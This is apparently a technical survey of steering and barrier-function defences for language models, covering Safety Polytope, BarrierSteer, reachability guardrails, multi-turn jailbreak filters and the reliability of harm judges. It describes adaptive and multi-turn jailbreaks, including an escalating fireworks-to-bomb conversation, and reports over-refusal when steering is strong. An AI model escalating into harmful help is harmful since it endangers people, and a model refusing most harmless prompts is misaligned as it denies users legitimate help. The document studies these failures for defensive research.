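Safety Polytope, the method of Chen and colleagues, corrects the hidden state at a single layer, the twentieth in their experiments against adversarial prompts. For each token, the system runs the model up to that layer, looks for the nearest state that satisfies all the learned inequalities, and completes the pass from that state. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on the polytope, calls the method post-hoc because training fits the boundaries to the hidden states of a frozen model.

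Here the "nearest" state is the one with the smallest sum of absolute changes across all coordinates, which favours changing few coordinates. In the half-space example, the nearest state becomes (2, −0.25), because the second coordinate has the larger weight and changing it by 1.25 is enough. The earlier solution, (1.4, 0.2), changes the coordinates by 1.4 in total.

The actual region has no such simple solution, because the inequalities apply to features that an extra layer computes from the hidden state. Chen and colleagues replace the strict constraints with penalties. They take 100 gradient steps on a loss equal to the distance from the original state plus a weighted sum of all violations.

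A penalty can leave a state outside the region. In the half-space example, z violates the limit by 5. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the objective is 0.2·5 = 1 if z stays put and 1.25 if it moves to the boundary, so the best choice is not to move. With a weight of 0.3, staying put gives 1.5, so moving is better. Even with a sufficient weight, 100 steps may not reach the solution.

Another term lowers the loss for states deeper inside the polytope. Its weight was zero for Ministral 8B and 0.0001 for Llama 2 7B, but 5,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, compared with a weight of 10 on violations. For Qwen2, the procedure therefore mostly pushes states further inside instead of finding the nearest safe state.

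Chen and colleagues bound how many labelled examples are enough to learn a polytope to a given accuracy, but they do not prove an invariance theorem. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. It grows slightly faster than the number of facets and with the inverse square of the margin between safe and unsafe examples, so halving the margin roughly quadruples it. It assumes that a polytope can separate the examples perfectly and that training can find it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify. Even if the assumptions hold, the bound covers only classification, not how generation proceeds after a correction.

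### Safety Polytope against adversarial prompts

The experiments measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. For each model, Chen and colleagues trained the polytope on 80% of the prompts from the three most effective attack methods and tested it on nine methods. The nine included an adaptive attack, excluded from training, that searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

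| Model | All nine attacks, unsteered | All nine, steered | Adaptive attack, unsteered | Adaptive, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 60% | 2% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 100% | 14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 100% | 100% |

Steering changed accuracy on MMLU by at most 0.1 percentage points. The hard filter described earlier used the same kind of polytope but more than halved Ministral's accuracy. Steering presumably edits many of the same harmless states, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

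With steering, the average attack success rate on Qwen2 was 11.81%, almost all of it from the adaptive attack, which still succeeded every time. Steering reduced the success rate of the other eight attacks to about 0.8%.

A comparison with an ordinary neural classifier shows that detecting harmful states well is not enough to steer them well. The classifier had about as many parameters as the polytope and was more accurate on Ministral's states (92.9% versus 90.8%). But when Chen and colleagues used it in the same steering procedure, the attack success rate averaged about 41% over the nine attacks, compared with about 3% for the polytope. They attribute the difference to the polytope's geometry.

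Flat boundaries alone do not explain the difference. Without the extra layer of features, the polytope's faces are planes in the space of hidden states, and seven attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.7% with the layer. The layer had little effect for Qwen2.

A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that the answers are useful. Chen and colleagues observed that steering often made Ministral's responses to attacks incoherent. On ordinary conversation tasks, which a language model scored, Ministral averaged 7.26 without steering and 8.33 with it, while Qwen2 averaged 6.03 without steering and 5.49 with it. Chen and colleagues attribute such changes to fluctuations in the judge's scores, and they found the answers to these tasks coherent, without signs of refusal.

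### BarrierSteer's correction

Tran and colleagues replace the gradient steps with a formula and the flat-faced constraints with the curved barriers described earlier. Their method, BarrierSteer, also works at layer 20. It treats the change from the previous token's state, z₍ₜ₋₁₎, to the current one, zₜ, as a velocity u₀ = zₜ − z₍ₜ₋₁₎. It then looks for the velocity u closest to u₀ that satisfies

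∇B(zₜ)·u ≥ −a·B(zₜ),

where B is the merged barrier, ∇B is its gradient, and a is a positive number called the steering strength. The system replaces zₜ with z₍ₜ₋₁₎ + u.

For a single merged barrier, this is again a projection onto a half-space, except that the vector to correct is a velocity. If u₀ misses the required rate by g, the solution is

u = u₀ + (g/|∇B|²)·∇B.

In the half-space example, the barrier is flat, with B = 5 − w·z, so ∇B = (−3, −4). Suppose the previous state is (1, 0), with B = 2, and the current one is (2, 1), with B = −5. The velocity u₀ = (1, 1) then changes B at a rate of −7. With a = 0.1, the rate must be at least 0.5, so it is 7.5 too low. The correction is 0.3·(−3, −4) = (−0.9, −1.2), which gives u = (0.1, −0.2). Adding u to the previous state gives (1.1, −0.2), where B = 2.5.

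Most of this correction cancels the drop in B since the previous token. With a flat barrier, each correction sets the barrier value to B(z₍ₜ₋₁₎) − a·B(zₜ), which here is 2 + 0.5. The steering strength controls only the second term. This may be why very weak steering works against ordinary attacks. On Qwen2, a strength of 0.001 reduced the attacks' success rate from 23.89% to 0.20%.

The formula also saves a lot of time. On Qwen2, BarrierSteer added 2.40 milliseconds for each token it steered, compared with 190.67 for Safety Polytope's 100 gradient steps. These figures exclude the model's own computation and the tokens that needed no steering. In a test, generating complete answers took 35.3 seconds without steering, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with Safety Polytope.

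### What the theorem assumes

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction preserves the merged safe set locally and moves states outside it back towards it. The proof starts at zₜ and assumes that the hidden state then moves exactly as the filter commands, dz/dt = u, for one unit of time. Under this assumption, B changes at the rate ∇B·u. If the barrier condition holds throughout the step, the argument for continuous barriers gives

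B(z′) ≥ e^(−a)·B(zₜ),

where z′ is the state at the end of the step.

In the example, moving from zₜ = (2, 1) at velocity u would lead to (2.1, 0.8), where B = −4.5 satisfies the lower bound of −5·e^(−0.1), or about −4.52. But the method starts from the previous state, and the state it writes may not satisfy the bound. Suppose the previous state was (3, 1), with B = −8. The velocity u₀ = (−1, 0) raises B at a rate of 3, which is more than the required 0.5, so the filter leaves the current state at (2, 1), where B = −5 is below the bound.

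The assumption is also unrealistic from one token to the next. The language model computes the next hidden state by running a new token through its first 20 layers. In a standard transformer, those layers use the earlier tokens' vectors computed before the correction, so editing the output of layer 20 affects the next token's state at that layer only by changing which token is chosen. The theorem doesn't limit how far that new state can be from the corrected one. To prove forward invariance by induction, Tran and colleagues would need a barrier condition that relates each state to the one the model actually produces next, but they explicitly claim only a one-step approximation.

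The published algorithm's trigger further weakens the invariance result. With a single barrier, the algorithm acts only after the state has left the safe set. The guarantee that safe states stay safe then applies to states that the algorithm does not correct, and the useful part of the theorem is the guarantee that unsafe states return to the safe set. With a = 0.1, the bound requires the violation to shrink by only about 10% in one step.

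A curved barrier also creates a sampling problem, because the filter computes the gradient once while the true gradient changes as the state moves. Tran and colleagues state that a corrected state may still be outside the safe set and that their method offers no worst-case guarantee for the text, so the case for BarrierSteer rests mainly on experiments.

### BarrierSteer on unseen behaviours

Tran and colleagues divided the 400 harmful behaviours in HarmBench into 320 for training and 80 for evaluation. They used nine attack methods for both, ranging from automated searches to prompts written by people, and kept a tenth, adaptive attack for evaluation only. The split by behaviour tests whether a barrier detects kinds of harm absent from its training data, although it was trained on the nine shared attack methods. The same classifier labelled the training responses and judged the final answers,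 so errors in how it classifies harm would affect both.

They compared BarrierSteer with their own runs of Safety Polytope:

| Model | Nine attacks: unsteered | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: unsteered | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 70% | 67.33% | 53.00% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 74% | 70.00% | 19.60% |
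| Llama 2 7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 72% | 76.00% | 1.60% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 62% | 63.33% | 24.80% |

BarrierSteer almost eliminated success by the nine known attack methods, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma, down from 70%. That drop could be due to chance, because the result had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over five runs, which gives the mean a standard error of about 10. Other steering strengths did not clearly improve on 70% either, with average success rates between 64% and 73%. Adaptive attacks can search for prompts that the defence handles badly, so a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks does not predict how well the defence will work against them.

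Some simpler methods matched or beat BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack, but they made the models less useful. Removing one fixed direction from Gemma's hidden states reduced the attack's success rate to 32%, but it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.2% to 49.5%. Adding safety reminders to Llama 2's prompt reduced the success rate to 2%, about the same as BarrierSteer, but the model refused 68% of harmless test prompts instead of 42%.

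Safety Polytope performed much worse in this test than in the one Chen and colleagues ran. On Llama 2, they found that steering reduced the adaptive attack's success from 60% to 2%, whereas here it stayed above 70%. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to their stricter split, which keeps the evaluation behaviours out of training. They also used different steering settings, with a weight of 0.0001 on depth inside the polytope for every model, including Qwen2, where Chen and colleagues had used 5,000. On Gemma, they found that changing the weight on violations made little difference, but that does not show whether the depth weight matters. The comparison may therefore understate how well a carefully tuned polytope can work.

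To test correction separately from detection, Tran and colleagues let the learned barrier decide when to intervene on Gemma but replaced its correction with a fixed one. The success rate of the nine attacks was 18.17% when they added a fixed vector, 12.50% when they removed a fixed direction, and 0.00% with the full method. So most of the benefit comes from adapting the direction and size of the correction to the current state.

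### The price of stronger steering

A designer can change the steering strength without retraining the barriers. On Qwen2, stronger steering made the adaptive attack less successful, but it also made the model refuse more harmless prompts and answer fewer questions correctly:

| Steering strength a | Adaptive attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
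| No steering | 62.00% | 27.60% | 55.69% | 24.94% |
| 0.001 | 56.80% | 28.00% | 55.72% | 13.03% |
| 0.01 | 24.80% | 29.44% | 55.65% | 12.95% |
| 0.1 | 12.67% | 60.13% | 50.24% | 12.36% |
| 1 | 2.67% | 76.93% | 37.80% | 7.25% |

The refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that tests for excessive caution. At the highest strength, Qwen2 refused about three quarters of these prompts, so much of its resistance to attacks at that setting may come from refusing almost everything that looks suspicious.

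The best strength also depends on the model. Tran and colleagues say they used 0.01 for their main results, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 match those for 0.1 in their more detailed comparison. Only Qwen2's figures match those for 0.01. This matters most for Ministral, where the adaptive attack succeeded 61.33% of the time at 0.01, compared with 19.60% in the main results. For Llama 2, the rate was 18.67% at 0.01, compared with 1.60%.

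Raising the strength to 0.1 for every model would have made Qwen2 refuse 60% of harmless prompts. At 0.2, Ministral's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21% to 68%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.6% to 10.3%. A designer would need to measure each model's resistance to attacks and ordinary performance before choosing a strength.

Tran and colleagues claim that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness. This is largely true of Gemma and Llama 2 at the settings in the main results. Gemma also stayed close to its original scores on tests of instruction following, truthfulness, conversation and difficult science questions. But Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost half at the default setting, from 24.94% to 12.95%.

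Something other than the barrier's correction may be the main cause of this loss. Qwen2's accuracy had already fallen to 13.03% at the weakest setting, and Safety Polytope and two methods with fixed directions also scored between 12.4% and 13.2%. Such similar results from different corrections suggest a shared cause, perhaps in how the researchers tested the steered models. Until someone identifies that cause, the Qwen2 results do not support the claim that the correction preserves usefulness.

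The same trade-off affects the experiment with 14 barriers described earlier, where steering reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.77% to 0.86%. Single barriers worked surprisingly well outside their own categories of harm. Used alone, a barrier reduced the share of harmful answers across all 14 categories to 4.74% on average, and even the one trained on copyright reduced it to 5.71%. The barriers probably respond to features common to many harmful answers.

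But these runs used a steering strength of 1, the setting at which Qwen2 refused 77% of harmless prompts in the other experiment. The barriers were different, so the refusal rate may have been too. Tran and colleagues report only harmful answers for the 14-barrier experiment, so we don't know how many harmless requests the model would still have answered.

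## When the starting point counts as safe

A system can check that generation starts inside the safe set by scoring the prompt (the first-token filters also check how fast the score is changing). But a low score does not show that a safe continuation exists.

### A dead end in a small tree

Suppose an answer has two tokens left, with two candidates for each. The barrier values of the texts are:

```
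Start (b = 0.4)
├── A (b = 0.3)
│   ├── A1 (b = −0.2)
│   └── A2 (b = −0.1)
└── B (b = 0.1)
    ├── B1 (b = 0.2)
    └── B2 (b = −0.3)
```

Text A is well inside the safe set, but both of its continuations are outside. The one-step token filter does not protect against such dead ends. With λ = 0.5, the text after Start needs a barrier value of at least 0.2, so the filter permits A and blocks B, the only route to a safe ending. With λ = 0, it permits both, and generation still gets stuck whenever the selector draws A.

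Dead ends become visible when one works backwards from the end. Let V(x) be the lowest barrier value along the best available route from x to the end of the answer. For a finished answer, V(x) = b(x). For an unfinished one,

V(x) = min(b(x), best V among the continuations of x).

This gives V(A) = min(0.3, −0.1) = −0.1 and V(B) = min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1, so V(Start) = min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.1. The maximal safe set contains the texts with V ≥ 0, which are Start, B and B1. Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) states the same recursion for control systems without a time limit.

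If V is at least zero at the start, a filter that permits only tokens with V ≥ 0 always has a token to choose. V(x) ≥ 0 means that b(x) ≥ 0 and that some continuation also has V ≥ 0, so the same argument applies at the next token. V is also a control barrier function. Since V(x) is never higher than the highest V among the continuations, some token always satisfies V(next) ≥ λ·V(x), whatever the retention factor λ. The existence of such a token is the premise that Miyaoka and Inoue could not prove for a sentiment score.

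V is hard to compute. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a text has about 16 billion possible two-token continuations, and each further token multiplies that number by 128,000. Researchers therefore train a network to estimate V.

### Guardrails trained on outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train such a network for AI agents, language models that act through their text. They define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a car hitting an obstacle or a shopping cart exceeding its budget. The barrier function is the distance to failure, such as the budget minus the cart's total, so it does not depend on a harm classifier.

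Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with one billion parameters. They fine-tune it by trial and error in a simulator to estimate, for each candidate action, how far from failure the agent will stay if it takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate for the agent's own action is positive, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

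To prevent gibberish, ReGuard chooses only among the tokens that make up the top 90% of the original model's probability. This also shrinks the maximal safe set, because fewer interventions are available.

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. The controller reads a text description of the scene and answers a multiple-choice question about steering. ReGuard chose every action itself in this comparison:

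| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

As a monitor, ReGuard recognised safe actions much better than unsafe ones. It approved 99% of the actions from which its own recovery policy then kept the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those from which the policy then failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. For a guarantee, missing unsafe actions is worse than flagging safe ones, because the filter lets the agent enter states it cannot get out of.

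They also let other language models drive and had ReGuard intervene only when necessary. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a failure. This classifier could only stop the car. Stopping ended the simulation, so the classifier had the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy made little difference, even though that policy reached the goal 81.9% of the time when driving alone. The classifier did not detect dead ends, so it often flagged danger when recovery was no longer possible.

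### Forecasting offensive text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to ordinary text. A classifier trained on tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the barrier function is 0.5 minus that probability. A network uses the hidden state at layer 20 to estimate the lowest barrier value that the rest of the answer will reach.

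Karnik and Bansal compute this value for a model that runs without intervention and always takes the most likely token. The result is a forecast and does not define the maximal safe set. If the model in the tree prefers A and then A2, the forecast at Start is −0.1, although V(Start) is 0.1. They describe harm as inevitable when the value is negative, but this is true only if nobody intervenes, and their method steers the model in exactly these cases. If a positive forecast is exact, leaving the model alone is safe. With random sampling, however, the selector may depart from the forecast path.

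They trained one version of the network on the worst point of each answer and another on the final score only. On Llama 2 7B, the first version flagged 98.5% of the answers that ended up offensive and passed 75.0% of the others, compared with 96.0% and 84.0% for the second. The first version also warned earlier, on average 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text. Most of its warnings may be false, though. On one of the test sets, 14% of Llama 2's unsteered answers were offensive. At that rate, it would flag about 350 of every 1,000 answers, and roughly 215 of those would be inoffensive.

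When the estimated value falls to a chosen threshold, the system tries random changes to the hidden state within a fixed radius and applies the one with the highest estimate. Nothing ensures that any of these changes leads to a safe answer. For prompts that led to offensive answers without steering, the first version made 85% of the answers inoffensive with Qwen2-1.5B, 73% with Llama 2 and 54% with Falcon-7B. The classifier that judged these answers also defines the barrier. Some steered answers stopped making sense, such as one that asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

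### When the value function is itself learned

The proof for the exact V does not carry over to an estimate, and Pandya and colleagues say that they offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard. Part of the problem arises even with perfect training. Repeated updates with the exact recursion need not converge to a single solution, so both groups use a discounted version. In simplified form, it is

V(x) = (1 − γ)·b(x) + γ·min(b(x), V(next)),

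where γ is slightly below 1 and V(next) is the value after the next step. Suppose that b = 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure at b = −0.1. The exact value is −0.1 at all earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.089 one step before the failure and about +0.005 ten steps before it. A network that solves this equation perfectly would therefore classify a doomed state as safe. With γ = 0.999, the sign changes 96 steps before the failure. (ReGuard's driving version adds a term for reaching the goal, so this example does not explain its errors there.)

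Estimation errors add up over an answer. Suppose a learned estimate W is always within e of the exact V, and the filter always picks the token with the highest W. W may be too high by e for the chosen token and too low by e for the best one, so V can fall by up to 2e per token. If V starts at 0.5 and e = 0.01, the guarantee covers 25 tokens.

However, W can be inaccurate as long as every text with W ≥ 0 also has b ≥ 0 and at least one continuation with W ≥ 0. The filter can then keep generation among these texts, by the same argument as for V, even if W is far below V and rejects many recoverable texts. A system can test this condition at the current text, but if the test first fails at A, the system is already in the dead end, so a proof has to cover every text that generation might reach. In robotics, *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) adds weaker, probabilistic guarantees to a learned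 value function after training.

### When the user moves too

In a conversation, the model chooses its replies but not the user's messages. The recursion becomes

V(x) = min(b(x), best over replies of the worst V over the user's next messages).

A reply with a low harm score can therefore have a negative V because of a single possible follow-up, even if few users would send it.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) illustrate this in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* with a user who asks how to make fireworks and bombs. The model refuses. The user then asks about work in a fireworks factory, the production process, and how it differs from making a bomb, and finally asks for both processes. The model answers all of these follow-up questions, including the last. Hu, Robey and Liu call an earlier reply "non-invariant" if it is harmless but some reasonable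 next message would lead this model to give a harmful reply.

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that content classifiers are at best rough approximations of safe sets and cannot ensure forward invariance across turns. A classifier tests the current reply but doesn't restrict where the next message may lead. This objection is weaker for a chatbot that can always refuse. If the classifier judges each reply correctly in light of the whole conversation, and the system replaces every failing reply with a safe refusal, then every displayed reply passes. The objection is stronger when harm builds up through replies that pass individually. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a support agent that misses signs of self-harm risk spread over several turns. In tests with adversarial conversations, *SafeDialBench* (2025) found that safety scores typically stayed stable for three or four turns and then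 dropped sharply.

Hu and colleagues train a network to track the conversation and predict whether the reply to the user's next message would be harmful. Their barrier function has the opposite sign to b, so it is negative only if the network predicts a safe reply to every reasonable next message. Under their theorem, the conversation stays safe if the function is negative at each turn and would also be negative at the following turn whatever the user sends. Nobody can list all reasonable messages, so a corollary assumes that the message actually sent is the most harmful one available, both for this turn and for the next. A real user's message may not be the most harmful, so a safe prediction for it reveals little about the other messages the user could have sent.

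In use, the system just blocks each message that the network predicts will lead to a harmful reply. It updates its state from the user's messages alone. It therefore computes the same state for two models that reply differently to the same messages, even if one has revealed much more than the other.

The network learned from attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. For training, Hu and colleagues assumed that the last three turns of each attack were already non-invariant, since the true turning point is unknown. They then tested the filter on other models. The attack success rates before and after filtering were:

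| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |

The reductions are large, but about a quarter of the Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o and o1 still succeeded, so the filter did not keep those conversations in the safe set. These results use a clearance of 0.001 on the network's output. With that clearance, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.0% to 46.7%. Without a clearance, it fell only to 64.5%, so many messages evidently score very close to the boundary. In one conversation about heist films, the filter blocked a request for a robbery plan at 0.0002, where negative values pass, and accepted a reworded request at −0.0009.

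A less demanding approach is to simulate a particular user instead of preparing for the worst one. Which states are recoverable then depends partly on that user. Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre and only had to word the advice. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who heeded only urgent warnings.

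### Refusing, rolling back and recovering

A system needs a fallback when the prompt is already outside the safe set or no candidate token passes the safety check. The simplest fallback is to refuse. The guarantee covers a refusal only if it scores as safe, which it may not if the classifier also scores the prompt. For example, a hateful prompt might have a harm score of 0.98, and the same prompt followed by a polite refusal 0.93, which is still above a threshold of 0.9. Scoring only the answer solves this and gives every prompt the same starting point, but the classifier then lacks the context to determine what an answer like "Yes, you should" agrees to.

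If the filter may end an answer at any point, every text with b ≥ 0 can be continued safely by stopping. This removes dead ends like A, but answers may break off mid-sentence. For an agent, stopping can itself be dangerous. Pandya and colleagues point out that a system that refuses to steer a fast car towards safety can cause an accident.

Rolling back means deleting some tokens and trying again. In the tree, deleting only the last token of A2 leads back to A, where every new attempt fails too. The system has to return to Start, the last text with V ≥ 0, even though A also has b ≥ 0. *RBCBF*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses how far to go back based on the risk that accumulated along the text, which it treats as the cause of a violation at the end. It then changes the next-token probabilities to satisfy several rules at once. In tests with adversarial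 prompts, it produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods and substantially reduced repeat violations.

Rollback protects the reader only if the deleted text has not yet appeared on the screen. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a guard model with a buffer of recent tokens that the system can still correct. The system can go back only as far as the buffer reaches, so if the buffer holds 40 tokens and the dead end began 60 tokens ago, rollback cannot help.

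Another approach is to train the model to undo its own mistakes. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2025), the model learns to produce a special token that discards an unsafe start to its answer. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 6.1% to 1.5%. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains models to backtrack using safe texts with violations inserted. Both methods depend on the model recognising its mistake, so they offer no invariance guarantee. Rollback also cannot delete the user's prompt, and if V is negative at the prompt, every continuation using the permitted tokens fails.

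Recovery means starting outside the safe set and steering back into it. In one of ReGuard's shopping tests, the cart began above its $50 budget, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. V as defined above is negative at such a start because it counts the current violation. But only the total at checkout matters to the customer, so a value function for recovery has to ignore earlier violations. ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, while the Llama model ReGuard was built on met it for five. With so few carts, a difference of two is weak evidence of improvement.

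The ordinary barrier condition guarantees only a gradual return to safety. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) adds a deadline for control systems. A token filter could do something similar by raising the minimum barrier value in equal steps. If b starts at −0.08 and the deadline is four tokens, the minimums would be −0.06, −0.04, −0.02 and 0, while the ordinary condition with λ = 0.5 would still allow −0.005 after the fourth token. The filter would again need tokens that meet each minimum.

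*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) relaxes invariance, allowing a system to leave a set as long as it returns within a fixed time. For text, this would permit a sentence whose opening scores as unsafe, as long as the score returned to the safe range in time. The system would have to withhold the sentence until then, so its buffer would need to be at least as long as the longest permitted excursion.

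## Whether a low score means harmless text

Every barrier guarantee applies only to the harm score, but people care about whether the text can hurt anyone. When a filter scores hidden states, the later layers and the token selector still have to turn an accepted state into text. A token filter avoids this step because it scores text directly. With either filter, someone then reads the text in a particular situation, and a person who knows that situation judges whether it is harmful. A low score implies harmless text only if the link between score and harm holds at every step. Each step can fail even on the kind of data the score was trained on, and new kinds of data add further errors.

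### From an accepted state to a text

In the appendix to their paper on BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues discuss the first step. They write that a worst-case guarantee for the text would need a barrier whose safe set matched harmless text for all possible prompts and answers. They consider this unrealistic because training data are finite while the space of possible hidden states is extremely large, and because later layers and token selection can produce unsafe text from a state that the barrier accepts.

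The second problem is that two different prompts could lead to the same last-token vector at layer 20, and so to the same barrier value, but to different next words. Llama 2 7B is a transformer with 32 layers, so 12 come after layer 20, where BarrierSteer acts. Each of these 12 layers mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens, including those of the prompt, which the filter does not change.

Token selection also adds some risk. Tran and colleagues ran their experiments with greedy search. Suppose that after an accepted state, the model gives a probability of 70% to a token that begins a refusal and 30% to one that begins a harmful answer. Greedy search always picks the refusal token, whereas sampling picks the harmful one 30% of the time. The filter can still intervene at the next token, but only if the barrier classifies the new state as unsafe.

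Tran and colleagues describe this gap between hidden states and text but do not measure it. One could measure it by taking all answers in which the barrier accepted every state and counting how many a judge finds harmful, but the published figures don't allow this. In the test with 14 categories of harm, a few of the steered answers were still harmful. In some of these, the correction may have left the state outside the safe set. In others, the barrier may have accepted every state. Only the second group is evidence of the gap, and the number of answers in it is unknown.

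### Errors in the labels

Every hidden state in a training answer gets the label of the whole answer, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer is labeled unsafe. The opposite error, labeling harmful text safe, makes the barrier accept harm. Suppose a 400-token answer contains 30 tokens of usable instructions for breaking into a house, surrounded by warnings, and the classifier that supplies the labels rates the whole answer safe. The hidden states for those 30 tokens then enter the training data as safe.

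Such errors do not average out over the large number of training states. For each of the 14 categories, Tran and colleagues obtained 131,072 labelled states from 320 training behaviours, or about 410 per behaviour. One wrong verdict can therefore produce hundreds of labels that are wrong in the same direction.

The HarmBench classifier supplied these verdicts and also classified the final answers. If it misses some kind of harm, the barrier learns to accept that harm and the evaluation counts the resulting answers as harmless, so none of the reported success rates would show the mistake.

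Unfinished text causes a different kind of error, as Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge for their sentiment classifier. Some fragments have no correct rating to learn. The opening "People who say that immigrants are criminals" may continue with "are wrong" or with "have a point", so a person asked to rate it would have to guess. A classifier trained only on finished texts may score the last three words as if they were a complete statement. The token filter then blocks the sentence, even if the full version would have passed. If the classifier instead rates a harmful fragment as safe, the filter misses a chance to steer the text away from harm.

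### Identity terms and dialect

A classifier with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on texts that mention particular groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short texts. Many of its sentences exist in seven versions that differ only in the group they mention. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful texts) above 0.95.

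Two of the models nevertheless missed more hate against women than against other groups in otherwise identical sentences, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences (about 9%) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 1% for the other six groups. One of the sentences it missed was "I really can't stand women like you."

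The models also had to explain each verdict. In 22 of Hy4's 30 misses, the explanation was that the sentence did not target a group or was personal dislike, but when the same sentence named another group, the explanation referred to that group's protected status. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, but the gap remained. If a barrier were built on such a score, its safe set would contain more abuse of women than of other groups, and the invariance proof would still hold.

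Dialect tends to cause false alarms instead. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one of them, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so some of the error was already in the labels. Sap and colleagues (2022) later found that annotators with more racist beliefs called anti-Black language toxic less often than others did, and African American English more often.

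Changing the threshold does not solve this problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model flagged a larger share of harmless texts in African American English than in Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

Identity terms can also cause false alarms when a classifier learns from data in which they appear mostly in abusive texts. The newer models seem to have largely overcome this. Wang and Song found that most differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when they compared identical sentences. They attribute these differences to reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

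### How often judges pass harmful answers

Harm judges are language models or smaller classifiers that decide whether an answer is harmful. For a guarantee, the most relevant error is the share of accepted answers that people consider harmful. Papers seldom report this figure, but three studies that compare a judge with human annotators provide enough data to calculate it. *SARSteer* (2025) tests a defence for models that accept audio, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents that keep a memory of past work, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines how a request's tense and language affect safety.

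| Study | Answers checked | Harmful according to people | Passed by the judge | Harmful among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 177 | 568 | 2 (0.4%) |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 186 | 274 | 3 (1.1%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 195 | about 91 | 26 (29%) |

The last study reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and describes this as one missed violation in ten, but it divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers, including the harmless ones. Its other figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Nearly three quarters of the sample was harmful, which is why so many of the answers the judge passed were harmful too.

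When harmful answers are rare, the share of harmful answers among those a judge accepts can be low even if the judge is bad at detecting harm. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on harmless prompts, automated judges missed 42% of the harmful answers and flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are harmful. At these rates, a judge would accept about 760 answers, of which about 13, or 1.7%, would be harmful.

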